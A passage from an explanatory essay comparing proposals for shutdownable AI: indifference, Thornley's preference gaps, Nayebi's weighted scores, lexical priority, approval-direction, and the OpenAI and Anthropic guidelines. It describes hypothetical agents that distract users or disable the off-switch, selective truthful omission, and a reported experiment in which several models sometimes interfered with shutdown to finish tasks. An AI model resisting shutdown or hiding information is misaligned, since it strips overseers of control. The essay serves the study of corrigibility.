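The repaired agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Even if the teacher will almost certainly switch it off on Friday, it may start a transfer that takes until Monday and would strand her money if interrupted. It also has no reason to keep the button working and would dismantle it for a gain of 0.01. Carey's attempt to compensate an agent in the 2017 shutdown games failed in a similar way. Defenders of indifference can reply that it was only meant to remove the incentive to resist, and that designers can add other objectives to protect the button. Nayebi adds such objectives, noting that indifference doesn't ensure that the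 agent is honest or that any systems it builds also accept shutdown.

### No preference about when it stops

Thornley's first theorem, described earlier, shows that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. A second result, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. To avoid this problem, Thornley proposes giving up completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

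Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths. It prefers a month in which the teacher's savings grow to a month in which they shrink. It has a preferential gap between either of those months and being switched off on Friday, like the teacher's gap between her two possible homes. The assistant had to learn about her gap, but its designers built this one in, so learning more about her doesn't remove it.

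Suppose the assistant produces 20 units of value for the teacher if she switches it off on Friday and 60 if it runs for the month, and the two are equally likely. It could distract her, which would reduce the value by 1 in either case but cut the chance of a Friday shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent that maximises expected value would distract her, because that raises the expected value from 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 to 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 59 = 55. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Distracting her would produce 19 instead of 20 if she switches it off on Friday and 59 instead of 60 if it runs for the month, so it doesn't distract her.

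An agent also needs a rule for choosing between gambles whose possible outcomes have different lengths. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents this way in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Each agent moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay the end of the episode. It played the same grid several times, and its reward shrank each time it repeated an episode length. The best strategy was therefore to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as possible at each length. The agents learned to do both, while agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning settled on one length. Because the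 training rewarded variety, random choices are only indirect evidence that an agent lacks a preference between lengths. The grids are also far simpler than anything the teacher's assistant deals with.

One objection is that shutdown is only one kind of correction. If a technician changes the assistant's goals while it runs, the length of its history need not change, so it may have an ordinary preference against the change. Thornley's supporters can answer that people could switch the assistant off first and retrain it afterwards. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the assistant avoids interfering with the switch only because interference usually uses some resources. If disabling the switch saved a little money at every possible length of its history, the assistant would disable it. Designers would need to add another objective to prevent that.

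### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's design supplies several such objectives. It gives the assistant five scores and adds them up, weighted so that the scores ranked below deference can't outweigh it. The example weights in the last column meet Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any harmful side effect scores −0.5 or worse.

| Objective | Score in one round | Weight |
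|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for the person's decision, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 if any is false | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the world scores as before on a list of side measures, such as a working power supply, otherwise negative | 5 |
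| Task | What the result is worth to the person | 1 |

If the assistant acts without waiting, it loses 20 points, because its deference score falls from 1 to −1 and the weight is 10. It could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, low impact and the task together, so it waits, whatever it believes about the task. Similarly, it would lose 12 points by lying and could gain at most 7.

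Nayebi's first theorem shows that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy for such an assistant is always to wait when it can, tell the truth, keep the switch working, avoid lasting side effects, and only then do the task as well as possible. This holds whatever the assistant and the person each know, and even if the person makes mistakes. In the earlier example, the assistant knew an action was worth 10 and the person was noisily rational, so deferring lost 1.19 on average. Nayebi's assistant would still defer, and the person would bear that loss.

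Constant waiting can also worsen results. In the original file-deletion game, always asking did worse than the best plan unless the assistant could say which code it had. Nayebi's assistant can send such messages, which would solve this problem. However, the truthfulness score rewards true statements even if they are incomplete. If the task score misrepresents what the teacher wants, the assistant could truthfully tell her everything that favours a fund and omit the rest.

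The formal definitions also have a gap. Nayebi counts the switch as working if the person's "off" leads to a shutdown state, and defines every state that can follow her "off" as a shutdown state. Even a disconnected switch counts as working under that definition, so the second score is always zero in the one-round game. A real version would need an independent test of whether the assistant is off.

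A second theorem covers assistants that have learned the five scores imperfectly. With the example weights, the chance of a failure, meaning that the assistant acts unasked, lies or causes a lasting side effect, is at most

3.2 × (planning error + 4 × largest error in the learned total)

With perfect planning, this stays below 1% only if the learned total is never wrong by more than about 0.0008, on a scale where disobedience lowers the total by 20. Nayebi describes the result as covering scores learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the *largest* error in any situation. As with the 1,000 investments, a model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong where it matters.

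The extension to many rounds covers only assistants that heavily discount future rewards. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can contribute. One of those margins is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With the example weights, γ would have to be below 0.009, which makes a reward in the next round worth less than a hundredth of the same reward now. An assistant that plans the teacher's retirement needs a much higher γ. It might still behave well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

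Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break these rules. That matters if somebody has tampered with an assistant, though checking the assistant's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi regards the remaining task, measuring the five scores well, as an ordinary machine-learning problem, and suggests, for example, measuring deference by the probability a language model assigns to stopping. This research is practical, but the largest-error condition makes the measurement much harder than usual.

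### Strict priority, with uncertainty as well

Nayebi's finite weights work because every score is bounded. Benavoli and colleagues, in their work on incomplete preferences, want obedience to outweigh the other stakes, however large they are.

They first show why a fixed value for being switched off can't work. Suppose being off is always worth 50 to the assistant. Staying on is then better when its task is worth 60, and being off is better when its task is worth 40, whatever the teacher says. The value has to depend on her instruction, so that being off is better exactly when she says "off". Even then, if obeying is worth 100, a task worth 150 outweighs it.

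They therefore give her instruction lexical priority, named for the way a dictionary orders words. The assistant compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of task value can outweigh one act of disobedience. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they treat one quantity as infinitely larger than another.

Benavoli and colleagues propose using this rule alongside uncertainty. Uncertainty about the teacher's preferences gives the assistant a reason to consult her about the task, though that reason would disappear if the assistant came to know her preferences fully. Allowing her preferences to be incomplete prevents the assistant from treating her as unreliable when she can't rank two options. Lexical priority makes it stop when she tells it to, even if it has no uncertainty left.

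Designers would probably have to write the priority in themselves, since Benavoli and colleagues concede that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data. Strict priorities also have a problem familiar from ethics. Almost anything the assistant does, including sending an email, slightly changes the chance that it will hear and carry out an order to stop. If the smallest such change outweighs any benefit, the assistant should do nothing but wait for orders. Designers could apply the priority only to orders that have already arrived, but then it wouldn't stop the assistant from making orders less likely to arrive. Treating very small changes as ties would be more practical, though someone would have to choose the threshold.

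### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 that an assistant should be approval-directed rather than aim at outcomes. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action if she thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

The teacher's assistant might calculate that the new fund is worth 72 to her and the old one 60, but expect her to rate "move the money after I said stop" at 2 out of 10 and "stop, then explain the figures" at 9. An approval-directed assistant would stop, because it chooses the action it expects her to rate highest. Learning more about her would make it more certain to stop, provided that she would disapprove of being overruled. In the off-switch game, learning more about the human instead weakened the AI's incentive to defer.

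She can only rate what she can understand, so a good move in a plan too complicated for her to follow may get a low rating. The assistant may therefore be less capable than one that pursues results directly. Christiano answers that she can have help with her judgements, including from other approval-directed assistants. Those assistants would then need to be trustworthy too.

The words "at length" create another problem. If the assistant predicts that the teacher would approve of moving the money after an afternoon with the figures, her order to stop no longer determines whether it stops. Designers could have it follow her immediate reaction instead, but they would lose the benefit of her second thoughts. A defender could reply that people, on reflection, would usually disapprove of an assistant that overruled them because it expected them to change their minds. This is plausible for the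 teacher, but her control would then depend on whether she would in fact disapprove, and on the assistant predicting that correctly.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI addresses this difficulty in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version under which GPT may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The teacher's assistant would therefore have to leave the money where it is today, even if it were certain that she will accept the new fund next week.

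OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions, much as Benavoli and colleagues recommend, and the new version keeps the same levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI rules that can vary between products, then instructions from developers, then those from users, and finally default guidelines that context can override. In the 2025 version, a model facing two conflicting root rules should default to doing nothing.

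The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec adds a root rule on supporting human oversight and correction. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the previous version, GPT must remain corrigible, which includes cooperating when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down, and stopping work when told to. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, even indirectly, and the rule also covers human control of future models. If it disagrees, it should raise the matter through legitimate channels where they exist. The August 2026 version already told the model not to aim at escaping shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

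The new rule is explicit that GPT's judgement may be wrong even when GPT is confident, and that this judgement does not override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing GPT. The duty to accept correction therefore doesn't weaken as the model becomes more confident. OpenAI still justifies this duty by the chance of error. A model convinced that it was not mistaken would find that justification weaker, but the rule would still apply to it.

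OpenAI's design differs from Russell's, in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI does want its models to know more about what people want. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

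The rules are less simple for ordinary users. In one example, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The case resembles Carroll and colleagues' example of a woman who changes her mind about healthy food. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception, rather than order the cake at once or refuse. Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The objection has some merit for someone fighting an addiction, but letting an earlier instruction override a later one also gives the model more room to refuse its user.

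A written rule also works only if training gets the model to follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully follow the updated document and is exploring new training methods. The gap between instructions and behavior can be large. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave older language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to their shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Putting the instructions to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what a user types, made most of the models *more* likely to resist.

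### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies less on rules than OpenAI's approach does. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. But both approaches call for much the same behaviour on oversight. Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to "broad safety", which mainly means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the present period of development. This generally comes before Claude's wider ethical judgement when the two conflict.

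Anthropic lets Claude refuse to take part in something it finds wrong and argue openly against a decision, but Claude must not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down or retrained. An approval-directed assistant might accept correction because it predicts that someone would want it to. Anthropic, by contrast, wants Claude to value safety for its own sake as well as for the reasons Anthropic gives, so that the commitment would remain if Claude stopped finding those reasons convincing.

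Anthropic asks Claude not to resist correction even when Claude is confident that resisting would be good, and even if Claude is right, because people don't have Claude's evidence and need an AI they can trust on the evidence they do have. The owners of the 1,000 assistants were in the same position, since they couldn't tell sound assistants from faulty ones. Anthropic accepts that the policy has a downside if Claude's values are good, and expects to allow more independence as ways of establishing trust improve.

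Critics may reply that a model trained to act against its own considered judgement could learn to distrust that judgement everywhere, or could follow the rule only when it expects to be watched. Anthropic responds by explaining its reasons, in the hope that Claude will share them. Reading the constitution can't show whether training produces that agreement or only the appearance of it, because that depends on the trained model.

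Confidence can also become a problem because both companies use the word "legitimate", which requires a model to judge whether the person giving an order has the right to give it. The model may be confidently wrong. Anthropic limits the damage by specifying what Claude should do if it has strong evidence that its normal chain of authority has broken down, for instance because someone has stolen the model. Claude should stop helping and become passive, but still not deceive anyone, escape or resist shutdown. An assistant that followed this rule would refuse to empty the teacher's accounts for someone who had stolen it, but would let that person switch it off.
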